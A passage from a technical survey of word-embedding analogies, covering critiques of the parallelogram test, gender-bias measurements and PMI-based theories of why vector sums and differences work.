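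Schluter also tested GloVe vectors of different sizes on the Google set:

| Dimensions | Standard test | Question words kept | Original vector lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 33.5% | 49.9% |
| 300 | 71.9% | 19.4% | 65.3% |

The score rises steadily with the number of dimensions when the question words are excluded, but the 300-dimensional vectors do worst when they are included. When the program wrongly returned a question word, it was C 99% of the time.

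The last column concerns another step in the standard test, rescaling every vector to length one before doing the arithmetic. GloVe's 300-dimensional vectors have an average length of about 5. Schluter objects that rescaling discards information the model had learned and inflates the score. Keeping the original lengths lowers the score substantially at 50 dimensions but by less than 7 points at 300, so this objection matters less for the vectors people usually use.

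Finally, Schluter criticizes the familiar picture of countries and capitals joined by parallel lines. Such pictures usually come from principal component analysis, which projects the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. If the countries form one cluster and the capitals another, the lines between the clusters will look roughly parallel even if they join countries to the wrong capitals.

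### The "computer programmer" analogy

Excluding question words had its most public effects on research into social bias. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news articles. They reported that the parallelogram rule completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" with "homemaker". Many later papers and popular articles cited this and similar examples as proof of bias.

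Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the code could not have returned "computer programmer", because that phrase is in the question. They changed the code to allow it and asked again:

| Question | Question words excluded | Question words kept |
|---|---|---|
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
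| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |

The standard test excludes the question words from the possible answers, so "doctor" cannot be the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", even if it is the unbiased one. The right-hand column, where the question words are included, does not show that the vectors are free of bias either. In Linzen's experiment the rule returned C in 93% of all questions, whatever their subject, so an unbiased answer is almost guaranteed. The analogy is therefore a poor test of bias in both cases.

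Such a question is also ambiguous. The answer "gynecologist" may reflect a stereotype about which doctors are women, or the fact that gynecologists treat women. Nissim and colleagues found that "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" gives "veterinarian", which fits the second reading.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had a further method, which did not require them to choose an occupation. It takes the pair "she" and "he" and searches for other pairs x and y with a high score:

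S(x, y) = cos(**she** − **he**, **x** − **y**) if the distance between **x** and **y** is at most δ, and 0 otherwise

With δ set to 1, the method pairs words x and y that are fairly close in meaning. Ten crowd workers judged each of 150 pairs it produced. At least half of the workers considered 29 of the pairs stereotyped, including "sewing : carpentry" and "nurse : surgeon". At least half considered 72 appropriate, such as "queen : king".

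This formula also can never rank "she is to doctor as he is to doctor" first, because when x and y are the same word, their difference is zero. Its output depends on the settings too. Bolukbasi and colleagues began with the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist", number 51,839. Nissim and colleagues fixed one word of the pair as "doctor" and varied the vocabulary size and δ. The formula's answer for "woman" was "midwife" at the original settings, "nurse" with 10,000 words, "gynecologist" with 100,000, and "doctors" with 10,000 words and δ lowered to 0.8.

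Researchers' expectations can also affect which analogies they report. In the first version of a 2019 paper, Manzini and colleagues reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had accidentally entered the question the wrong way round and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". In a later version, they reported "warzone" as the answer to one question, although Nissim and colleagues found that it ranked 7,172nd on average among the candidates.

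### Measuring bias without analogies

Nissim and colleagues do not deny that the vectors contain human biases, and other measurements support the view that they do. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words onto the direction from "he" to "she". This method does not search for an answer word, so it does not exclude any words. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male end. The ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. Rankings from word2vec and GloVe vectors had a correlation of 0.81, so the result is not specific to one model.

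In another experiment, crowd workers listed words stereotypically associated with men or women, such as "football" and "sewing". Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender and checked whether each word was closer to "she" or "he". This comparison predicted the stereotype for 89% of the words.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole sets of words. It adapts a psychological test that measures people's associations by their response times, as *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains. To test whether male words are closer to careers and female words to family, WEAT first computes for each word w

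s(w) = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words

The effect size is the average of s over the male words minus its average over the female words, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the words. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Caliskan and colleagues found that vectors trained on large public text collections consistently reproduce the biases known from the human test. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) urges caution about the size of the effect because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

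### Why C wins even when offsets are long

The regularity could exist even if the test for it is bad. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) tries to separate the question of whether the regularity exists from the question of whether the test measures it well. It starts with why C is usually the word nearest to the vector that the arithmetic produces.

Rogers and colleagues and Schluter had suggested that the offset B − A is too small to move the prediction away from C. Fournier and colleagues found that this is wrong for word2vec, where the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is that they point in different directions. Write **o** for **B** − **A** and **p** for **D** − **C**, and let all the word vectors have length one. The dot product of the predicted point with the right answer then has three parts:

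(**C** + **o**)·**D** = **C**·**D** + **o**·**p** + **o**·**C**

The term **C**·**D** measures the similarity within the pair, **o**·**p** measures the agreement between the offsets, and **o**·**C** does not depend on D. On BATS, the similarity within the pair was on average by far the largest of the three. The agreement between the offsets was positive for every relation but usually much smaller.

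For D to beat C, the point **C** + **o** must have a larger dot product with **D** than with **C**, which works out as

**o**·**p** > 1 − **C**·**D**

The squared length of **p** is 2(1 − **C**·**D**). So if the two offsets are equally long, the condition is that the cosine between them is above 0.5 (an angle below 60 degrees). In word2vec the average cosine between offsets is about 0.3 even for inflection, so C normally scores higher than D whether the offsets are short or long. Adding a long offset to C need not bring it near an unrelated word, because many directions in a 300-dimensional space lead towards no word.

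### True pairs against shuffled pairs

A cosine of 0.3 is too low for the parallelogram rule, but it could still reflect a real regularity. Judging this requires knowing what cosine to expect without any regularity. That baseline is above zero, because offsets between two clusters can be nearly parallel however the words are paired. Suppose France is at (0, 0), China at (0, 1), Paris at (10, 0) and Beijing at (10, 1). The two correct offsets are both (10, 0). The mismatched offsets, France to Beijing and China to Paris, are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 0.98. If the capitals were one unit away instead of ten, the correct offsets would still be parallel, but the mismatched ones would be at right angles.

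Fournier and colleagues therefore compare true pairs with shuffled ones. For the 50 word pairs in a BATS relation, they compute the cosine between every two offsets, which gives 1,225 values. Then they shuffle the second words, so that France might be paired with Beijing, and compute the cosines again. The pairing consistency score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means the correct pairing makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the true offsets are always more parallel.

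These are the results for the word2vec news vectors, averaged over the ten relations of each type:

| Type of relation | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflectional relations score clearly above chance. Derivational relations do too, although their accuracy on the standard test is very low. Relations based on facts about the world and dictionary relations score only slightly above chance. As a check, Fournier and colleagues scored artificial relations made of randomly matched words, and the scores were between 0.499 and 0.501.

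Word pairs that express facts about the world illustrate why the shuffled control is necessary. Their offsets are more parallel than those of derivationally related words, but most of this parallelism remains when the pairs are shuffled. Fournier and colleagues suspect that clusters of similar words also explain why some models do well on these relations in the standard test.

The new measure also changes which vectors score best. Numberbatch, a set of word vectors made from text and a hand-built network of facts, scored 36% on the inflection questions in the standard test, against 69% for word2vec. But its pairing consistency for inflection was 0.924, the highest of the six sets Fournier and colleagues compared. GloVe's pairing consistency was close to word2vec's for inflection, at 0.860, and somewhat higher for facts, at 0.623.

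Relations whose words are more similar tend to score higher on pairing consistency, so the measure is not completely independent of nearness. Fournier and colleagues consider this reasonable because, if "France" and "Paris" differ mainly in being a country and a capital, they should be similar in other respects.

*On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) estimated how much information each clue gives about the answer. The A:B pair helped much less than nearness to C, and in one group of questions it made the search harder. The pair gave more information for inflection than for most other relations in BATS.

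Fournier and colleagues recommended abandoning the standard test, but researchers still use it. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared eleven models on BATS with the input words excluded from the candidate answers, whereas *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* kept them in because of Linzen's criticism.

### How much of an offset is shared

After these controls, the original claim that a relation such as "plural of" corresponds to one constant offset holds only in a weaker form. Each offset, rescaled to length one, can be modeled as the sum of a part common to the whole relation and a part specific to the word pair, with the specific parts at right angles to the common part and to each other. The cosine between two offsets then equals the common part's share of the squared length. By this estimate, that share is about 30% for a typical offset in inflection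 and 3% in dictionary relations.

The evidence is weaker for the examples that made vector arithmetic famous. In BATS, capitals and male–female pairs both count as facts about the world, a type with an average pairing consistency of 0.559. That average covers ten relations, so a few could still be strong, and gender may be one of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated the difference between the two words in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". The differences were not parallel, but a single direction accounted for most of their variation. Ten random vectors showed no dominant direction. The comparison did not include shuffled pairs, so the result could reflect a general gap between male and female words rather than a consistent offset within each pair.

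## Why adding "capital" to "Germany" gives "Berlin"

Researchers have tested sums of word vectors far less than offsets. The 2013 paper by Mikolov and colleagues illustrates them with one table, which gives five selected sums and the four words or phrases nearest to each:

| Sum | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech + currency | koruna | Check crown | Polish zolty | CTK |
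| Vietnam + capital | Hanoi | Ho Chi Minh City | Viet Nam | Vietnamese |
| German + airlines | airline Lufthansa | carrier Lufthansa | flag carrier Lufthansa | Lufthansa |
| Russian + river | Moscow | Volga River | upriver | Russia |
| French + actress | Juliette Binoche | Vanessa Paradis | Charlotte Gainsbourg | Cecile De |

None of the lists contains either of the words added. If two vectors have equal length and are at most 90 degrees apart, their sum has a cosine of at least 0.71 with each of them. The program therefore almost certainly left those words out, as it did in the analogy test.

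*Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) tested ten relations from BATS with sums such as "thailand" + "capital" = "bangkok", always taking the second word from the name of the relation. Skip-gram scored 0.028 and GloVe 0.067 on mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. The ranking covers the whole vocabulary, including the two words in the sum, which probably take the top two places nearly every time. If so, a perfect method would score only about 0.33, and the right answer ranked third in at most about 8% of skip-gram's sums. The famous examples are therefore far from typical, at least for relations chosen in this way.

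### Adding vectors multiplies probabilities

Mikolov and colleagues explained the successes by looking at skip-gram's softmax, in which the probability of a context word c near a word w is proportional to exp(**w**·**c**). Write **a** for the vector of "Germany" and **b** for that of "capital". Then

exp((**a** + **b**)·**c**) = exp(**a**·**c**) · exp(**b**·**c**) ∝ p(c | Germany) · p(c | capital)

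where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every c". Putting the summed vector into the softmax therefore gives the product of the two words' context distributions, rescaled to add up to one. Mikolov and colleagues compare this to a logical AND, because a context stays likely only if it is likely near both words.

The next table works through an invented example with five context words. The base rate is how often a context word occurs overall.

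| Context word | Base rate | Near "Germany" | Near "capital" | Product | Product ÷ base rate | Near "Berlin" | Near "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60% | 50% | 50% | 82% | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| embassy | 10% | 10% | 20% | 7% | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Bundestag | 10% | 20% | 14% | 9% | 29% | 30% | 3% |
| Bavaria | 10% | 18% | 2% | 1% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Louvre | 10% | 2% | 14% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 32% |

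For "Bundestag" the product is 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.028. The five products add up to 0.304, so "Bundestag" gets 9% of the total. "Bavaria" is common near "Germany" but rare near "capital", and "Louvre" is the reverse, so both get very small shares. The product makes "Bundestag" ten times as likely as "Louvre", which fits "Berlin" and rules out "Paris".

The argument also helps explain the odd result for "Russian" + "river". The AND applies to contexts, so the sum should be close to any word that occurs in contexts typical of both, whether or not it names a Russian river. "Moscow" is presumably close to the sum because it shares so many contexts with "Russian".

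The original explanation has a gap, however. Mikolov and colleagues reason that the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" lands near "Volga River" if that phrase often appears in the same sentences as both words. This would make "Volga River" a likely context of both words, and so give its output vector a high dot product with the sum. But the nearest-neighbour search compares input vectors. For "Volga River" to be the nearest neighbour, its own contexts must resemble the ones that "Russian" and "river" share.

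### Dividing by the base rate

In the product column "the" takes 82%, far more than it does near any of the four words. The reason is that each word's context distribution already reflects how common "the" is overall, so multiplying two of them counts its frequency twice. Suppose that "Germany" and "capital" occur independently of each other once we know that c is nearby. Bayes' rule then gives

p(c | Germany, capital) ∝ p(c | Germany) · p(c | capital) / p(c)

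Dividing by the base rate removes the extra count. The result, in the next column of the table, is very close to the distribution for "Berlin".

With negative sampling, addition performs this division automatically, because the dot products then approximate PMI minus a constant. Leaving the constant aside, adding the two vectors adds two PMI values:

PMI(Germany, c) + PMI(capital, c) = log [ p(c | Germany) · p(c | capital) / p(c)² ]

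For a word x to match the sum, its own PMI, which is log [ p(c | x) / p(c) ], must have the same value for every c. Multiplying both ratios by p(c) gives

p(c | x) = p(c | Germany) · p(c | capital) / p(c)

So if the vectors encode PMI, their sum points to a word with the corrected distribution, and if they come from the full softmax, it points to a word whose distribution is the uncorrected product.

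### A theorem that requires equally frequent words

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, made the softmax argument precise. They define a word as a paraphrase of a set of words if its context distribution is closer than that of any other word in the vocabulary to the distribution for the whole set. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the table, the corrected distribution has a divergence of 0.002 from that of "Berlin" and 0.64 from that of "Paris", so "Berlin" paraphrases "Germany" and "capital".

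For a set of m words, the division by the base rate becomes

p(c | w₁, …, wₘ) ∝ p(c)^(1−m) · p(c | w₁) · … · p(c | wₘ)

Under the theorem, the vector of the paraphrase is exactly **w₁** + … + **wₘ** if every word in the vocabulary is equally frequent. When p(c) is the same for every c, the factor p(c)^(1−m) is a constant and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves the softmax prediction for the summed vector, so the divergence is zero. A real vocabulary will rarely contain a word whose vector exactly equals the sum, so Gittens and colleagues recommend taking the word whose vector has the smallest angle to it.

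Without equal frequencies, the vector **x** of the paraphrase has to satisfy a more complicated condition:

Σ p(c | x) **c** = Σ p(c | w₁, …, wₘ) **c**

The average output vector must be the same under both distributions. Because p(c | x) depends on **x** through the softmax, finding **x** means solving a system of non-linear equations, which simple addition generally does not do.

Real word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the thousandth most common word occurs about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Gittens and colleagues concede that assuming equal frequencies is unrealistic, but point out that word2vec flattens the frequencies by discarding many occurrences of common words. Under its discard rule, a word 10,000 times as common as another ends up about 100 times as common, if both are above the threshold. Gittens and colleagues also cite Mikolov and colleagues as saying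 that this makes addition work better. But the scores that Mikolov and colleagues reported are not evidence that sums improve, because they were for analogies, in which one vector is subtracted and the base rate cancels.

### Errors that remain with PMI

Allen and Hospedales start from PMI instead of the softmax, so they do not need to assume that all words are equally frequent. They show that a word's vector differs from a sum of other words' vectors by two errors. The paraphrase error measures how much the word's contexts differ from those in which all the summed words occur together. The dependence error arises when the summed words do not occur independently, either overall or near a particular context word.

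The dependence error is large in practice. In 2016 Paperno and Baroni, in *When the Whole Is Less Than the Sum of Its Parts*, derived an exact formula for a phrase ab, such as an adjective followed by a noun:

PMI(ab, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + [ PMI(ab | c) − PMI(ab) ]

The bracket measures how much the presence of c changes the tendency of a and b to form a phrase. If it were always zero, addition would be perfect. Paperno and Baroni computed it for 4,700 English phrases and 872 context nouns, using only contexts with which the phrase had a positive PMI. The average PMI was 0.80 for the phrases, 0.55 for the adjectives and 0.63 for the nouns. Adding the last two gives 1.18, which is too high by almost half. The sum was too high on average for over 92% of the phrases.

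One reason the sum overshoots the phrase's vector is that the two words often share a topic. "Logical", "operator" and "logical operator" are all more common near "calculus". If the topic makes each of them eight times as likely, addition counts log 8 twice, but the phrase gains it only once. This harms nearest-neighbour search less than the size of the overshoot would suggest, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. The overshoot can change the nearest word only if its factor differs between contexts.

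Negative sampling adds another error by making every dot product too low by log k, where k is the number of negative samples. Adding two vectors doubles this shift, but the target word's vector has it only once, so every dot product is mismatched by log k, or 1.61 when k = 5.

Sums of word vectors depend on where the zero point lies, so Naito and colleagues moved it. They subtracted the frequency-weighted average of all word vectors from each one, and proved that the dot products then closely match PMI when PMI values are small. In their test of sums, this raised skip-gram's score from 0.028 to 0.071 and GloVe's from 0.067 to 0.078. An unweighted average did just as well for skip-gram, at 0.072, but slightly lowered GloVe's score. A misplaced zero point explains part of the failure, but most correct answers still ranked low after the correction.

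### More weight for the rarer word

The words in a sum do not contribute equally. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the rarer word counts for more. They assume that the dot products equal PMI − log k exactly, that each word's context vector is its word vector multiplied by a constant λ, and that every word has the same probability ρ of occurring in its own context window. The squared length of the vector of a word y is then given by

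λ‖**y**‖² = PMI(y, y) − log k = log ρ − log p(y) − log k

Rarer words have longer vectors, so they have more influence on the direction of a sum. For example, if "the" makes up 5% of the text and "apple" 0.005%, then with ρ = 0.1, k = 1 and λ = 1 their squared lengths are 0.69 and 7.60, which makes the vector for "apple" 3.3 times as long. If the two vectors are at right angles, their sum has a cosine of 0.96 with "apple" and 0.29 with "the". This is convenient because common words usually carry less information, and many methods for combining word vectors deliberately give them less weight.

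The assumptions cannot hold exactly. With k = 5 in the same example, "the" would have a negative squared length. Context vectors also cannot be a fixed positive multiple of the word vectors, because PMI tables from real text have negative eigenvalues. Ethayarajh and colleagues could not test the result directly, because one cannot count how often a sum of word vectors occurs in text. But Naito and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which words of medium and low frequency do have longer vectors than common ones. The effect disappears if the vectors are rescaled to length one before they are added.

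### Idioms and word order

Addition fails when the meaning of a phrase does not come from its parts. Mikolov and colleagues give the examples of "Air Canada", an airline, and "Boston Globe", a newspaper. The contexts shared by "air" and "Canada" may well concern weather or pollution instead of flights. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) call word2vec's claims about composition "excessive" in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, and give "hot dog", "give up" and sarcastic remarks as further examples.

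Mikolov and colleagues' remedy was to join such phrases into single tokens, as they did for their phrase analogies. Their program scores each pair of adjacent words by

score(a, b) = (n(ab) − δ) / (n(a) · n(b))

where n counts occurrences and δ is a constant that keeps pairs of very rare words from scoring high. It joins pairs above a threshold, and repeated passes build up longer phrases. This avoids addition for the phrases it catches, but it does not distinguish idioms from ordinary phrases that happen to be frequent.

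Adding word vectors can work even for a frequent phrase. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (Tian, Okazaki and Inui, 2015) studies the average of two word vectors, which points in the same direction as their sum. It proves an upper limit on the distance between this average and the vector computed directly from the phrase's contexts. The proof assumes Zipf's law instead of equal word frequencies. The more exclusively the two words occur together, the lower the limit. "Burkina" and "Faso", for instance, rarely occur apart, so each has nearly the same contexts as "Burkina Faso". The words in "tax rate" also occur separately, as "rate" does in "heart rate", so each has contexts that the other lacks. Tian and colleagues argue that the parts of the vectors that come from these unshared contexts are almost independent and tend to cancel in the average, while the shared part is reinforced.

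Newer embedding models use context and could in principle treat an idiom as a unit. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) added the embeddings of the two parts of 8,956 English compounds and compared each sum with the embedding of the whole. The average cosine was 0.85 for models from Google and Mistral and 0.61 for one from OpenAI, well above the values for random pairs of compounds. These averages show little about idioms, because the collection mixes transparent compounds such as "bookstore" with opaque ones such as "hotdog", and with Mistral's model invented compounds such as "zoodough" scored almost the same as real ones. Some of the similarity may also come from shared spelling.

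Addition also ignores word order, so "house" + "boat" and "boat" + "house" give the same vector, although a houseboat is not a boathouse. Tian and colleagues proposed a remedy that still uses a plain average. They give each word one vector for when it comes first in a pair and another for when it comes second, and label the surrounding words so that the two vectors in a pair share contexts only in the right order. In their experiments, they could use the resulting vectors to compare the meanings of ordered word pairs.

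## Why differences between word vectors repeat across pairs

Subtraction avoids two of the problems with sums. A PMI vector has one entry for each context word c, and the entry for a word w is log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]. The base rate p(c) is therefore in every vector, and it cancels when we subtract one vector from another:

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [ p(c | king) / p(c | queen) ]

The shift of log k from negative sampling cancels too. The offset "king" − "queen" is thus a list of log ratios, which measure how much more common each context word is near "king" than near "queen". It equals the offset "man" − "woman" exactly when

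p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

for every context word c. Most theories of word analogies start from this ratio condition or arrive at it.

### Ratios of context probabilities

The idea of using ratios comes from Pennington and colleagues, who illustrated it in the GloVe paper with "ice" and "steam". These are their figures from 6 billion words of text, converted to occurrences per million context words:

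| Context word | Near "ice" | Near "steam" | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 190 | 22 | 8.9 | 2.19 |
| gas | 66 | 780 | 0.085 | −2.47 |
| water | 3,000 | 2,200 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| fashion | 17 | 18 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

"Water" is common near both "ice" and "steam", and "fashion" is rare near both. Neither word helps to tell ice from steam, and for each, the ratio of its probability near "ice" to its probability near "steam" is close to 1. Only "solid" and "gas" have ratios far from 1.

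Pennington and colleagues then looked for a model in which differences between vectors encode these ratios. They wanted a function F such that

F((**w₁** − **w₂**)·**c**) = p(c | w₁) / p(c | w₂)

F has to turn subtraction on the left into division on the right, as the exponential function does. Using the exponential gives **w**·**c** = log p(c | w), and adding an adjustable constant for each word turns this into GloVe's objective. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) objected in *RAND-WALK* that this argument assumes the linear structure instead of deriving it from something more basic.

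The next table applies the ratio condition to the royal analogy, with invented counts per 10,000 context words:

| Context word | king | queen | king ÷ queen | man | woman | man ÷ woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 120 | 30 | 4 | 160 | 40 | 4 |
| she | 15 | 90 | 1/6 | 20 | 120 | 1/6 |
| crown | 40 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| bee | 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Crown" meets the condition because its ratio within each pair is 1, even though it is twenty times as common near the royal words. "Bee" breaks the condition because "queen" also refers to an insect.

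The parallelogram rule can still succeed. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, showed that with full PMI vectors, finding the word closest to "king" − "man" + "woman" means finding the word d with the smallest value of

Σ ( log [ p(c | man) / p(c | woman) ] − log [ p(c | king) / p(c | d) ] )²

where the sum runs over all context words. For "queen" only "bee" contributes, and the total is (log 8)² = 4.32. For "king" itself every ratio on the right is 1, so the total is (log 4)² + (log 6)² = 5.13. "Queen" wins even though one context in four does not fit. In real skip-gram vectors, "king" would usually win, as Linzen found when the question words were among the candidates, so the mismatches there must be larger.

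### From a long list of ratios to a short vector

Skip-gram vectors have far fewer entries than PMI vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that the ratio condition carries over if skip-gram's dot products match the shifted PMI values exactly. The condition for a context word c then becomes

**c**·[ (**king** − **queen**) − (**man** − **woman**) ] = 0

If this holds for every c, the vector in square brackets is at right angles to all the context vectors. If the context vectors span the whole space, that vector must be zero, so the two offsets are equal. The converse also holds, so the parallelogram is exact if and only if the ratios match in every context.

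In practice the vectors have too few dimensions for an exact match. Allen (2022) explains in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* that they would need at least as many dimensions as the rank of the PMI table, which is typically the size of the vocabulary.

The resulting errors are large enough that they could, in principle, ruin the analogies. When Arora and colleagues trained vectors to fit PMI, the average error was 17% per word pair. Judging one candidate answer involves six dot products, and the best answer typically beats the runner-up by less than this average error. A theory therefore has to explain why the errors do not ruin the analogies.

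### Text as a random walk

Arora and colleagues answer with a model of how text arises. In this model, a discourse vector **u** of length one represents what the text is currently about. The next word is w with probability

p(w | **u**) = exp(**u**·**w**) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(**u**·**w′**) over the whole vocabulary. After each word, **u** takes a small random step, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic.

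The main assumption is that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they spread evenly in all directions. If they crowded together in one direction, Z would be larger for topics that pointed that way. With an even spread, Z is nearly the same for every topic and can be treated as a constant. It remains to average over topics. For a random **u** in d dimensions, **u**·**w** roughly follows a bell curve with variance ‖**w**‖²/d, and the average of its exponential is exp(‖**w**‖²/2d). This gives

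log p(w) ≈ ‖**w**‖²/2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖**w** + **w′**‖²/2d − 2 log Z

Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from the second line leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ **w**·**w′**/d

This is the factorisation result again, but derived for short vectors, whereas Levy and Goldberg's derivation needs enough dimensions to fit every pair.

### How fewer dimensions can reduce noise

Arora and colleagues do not require the ratios to match exactly. They assume that for every pair a and b in a relation,

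log [ p(c | a) / p(c | b) ] = r(c) + noise

where r(c) is a pattern that all pairs in the relation share. The left-hand side is approximately **c**·(**a** − **b**)/d. Each context word therefore supplies one noisy equation about the offset **a** − **b**. There are n equations, one for each word in the vocabulary, but only d unknown coordinates. Finding the offset is like fitting a straight line through thousands of scattered points, where the errors in individual points largely cancel.

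If the noise is random, it spreads over all n dimensions of the full list, and only a fraction d/n of its squared length falls within the d dimensions that the word vectors can represent. If the shared pattern lies within those d dimensions, it is preserved, and the noise shrinks to about √(d/n) of its original size relative to the pattern. With 300 dimensions and the 68,430 words in Arora and colleagues' vocabulary, about a fifteenth of the noise remains (√(d/n) ≈ 0.066).

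This would explain why short vectors can do better at analogies than the full lists. Arora and colleagues reject the usual explanation, that smaller models generalise better, because the training objective doesn't include analogies, so there is no reason a smaller model should be better at them.

However, some departures from the shared pattern are systematic. "Bee", "hive" and "honey" are probably more common near "queen" than the pattern predicts. Since these words have similar vectors, their deviations point the same way and would not cancel.

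Arora and colleagues tested their assumptions on vectors trained on 3 billion words of Wikipedia. For 1,000 random topics, Z was mostly within 10% of its average. For each relation in the Google test set, they also computed the direction that best fits all the offsets. The offsets had an average cosine of 0.51 with this direction, so this direction accounts for roughly a quarter of their squared length. This is close to the 30% shared part of inflectional offsets in word2vec. With the second-best direction, the average cosine was 0.035, which Arora and colleagues take as a sign that the rest is noise. But the standard deviations were between 0.20 and 0.30, so that average is low partly because positive and negative values cancel. The test also did not include shuffled pairs as a control.

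Replacing each offset with an estimate of its relation's shared direction raised skip-gram's accuracy on the Google set from 70% to as much as 80%. Arora and colleagues call this method cheating, because it exploits the fact that many test questions share the same relation. A version that estimates the direction from neighbours of the example pair gained about 3 points. Both gains resemble the one Mikolov and colleagues got by averaging the offsets of ten example pairs.

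The model predicts the lengths of vectors less well. It predicts that common words have longer vectors, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues' theory predicts that rare words do. Arora and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between squared length and the logarithm of word frequency in vectors they had trained on an objective derived from their own model. The correlation was much weaker in word2vec and GloVe vectors.

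### Are word vectors evenly spread?

The even-spread assumption has a consequence we can check in the text itself. Let V be the table whose n rows are the word vectors. According to the model, the PMI table is approximately VVᵀ/d. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as VᵀV/d, a much smaller table that records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. If they spread equally in all d directions, the PMI table has d roughly equal eigenvalues and the rest are near zero.

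Korchinski and colleagues object that the eigenvalues of real PMI tables are broadly distributed, and that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues have recognisable meanings that correlate with analogy relations. The even-spread model cannot explain this, because when all the eigenvalues are equal, no direction stands out.

How serious this is depends on how strictly one reads the assumption. Lee, whose thesis Arora supervised, describes it as requiring all the eigenvalues to lie between 1 and 1 + δ for some small δ, after suitable scaling. The measured distribution doesn't meet that condition. But the noise-reduction theorem requires only that the vectors' spread in the narrowest direction is not too small a fraction of the typical spread. In Arora and colleagues' vectors, the typical spread was 34.3 and the smallest was 11. Eigenvalues depend on the square of the spread, so the smallest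 eigenvalue was about a tenth of the average. The eigenvalues are far from equal, but the theorem still applies with a weaker guarantee. In the worst case, the noise shrinks to about a fifth instead of a fifteenth.

The same measurements give little sign that an even spread is what makes analogies work:

| Vectors | Typical spread ÷ smallest spread | Accuracy on the Google set |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.4 | 73% |
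| Arora and colleagues' | 3.1 | 71% |
| Skip-gram | 3.1 | 70% |
| CBOW | 10.1 | 74% |

CBOW's vectors had the highest score, even though they are by far the least evenly spread and the theorem guarantees them hardly any noise reduction. Four sets of vectors are too few to establish a trend, and a worst-case guarantee may understate the real benefit. Ethayarajh and colleagues also cite Mimno and Thompson, who measured skip-gram's vectors in 2017 and found that they are generally not evenly spread.

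### Analogies as shared changes of context

Allen and Hospedales make no assumption about how the vectors are spread. They start from paraphrasing, which they extend from single words to sets of words. Two sets paraphrase each other if the contexts where all the words of one set occur together have the same distribution as the contexts where all the words of the other do.

A paraphrase can also describe a change from one word to another, which Allen and Hospedales call a word transformation. If "man" and "royal" together paraphrase "king", then adding "royal" turns "man" into "king". Subtracting a word means adding it to the other side of the paraphrase. For example, if {man, queen} paraphrases {king, woman}, then adding "queen" and subtracting "woman" turns "man" into "king". Allen and Hospedales define an analogy as two pairs of words that share a transformation, so the same additions and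 subtractions must turn "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen".

Adding "queen" and subtracting "woman" turns "woman" into "queen" trivially, because {woman, queen} paraphrases itself. The whole analogy therefore reduces to one requirement, that words near both "man" and "queen" have the same distribution as words near both "woman" and "king". For each context word c, the PMI values then satisfy

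PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + e(c) + [ s(c) − s\*(c) ] − [ t − t\* ]

with the error terms

- e(c) = log [ p(c | man, queen) / p(c | woman, king) ], the paraphrase error
- s(c) = log [ p(woman, king | c) / ( p(woman | c) p(king | c) ) ], the dependence between "woman" and "king" near c
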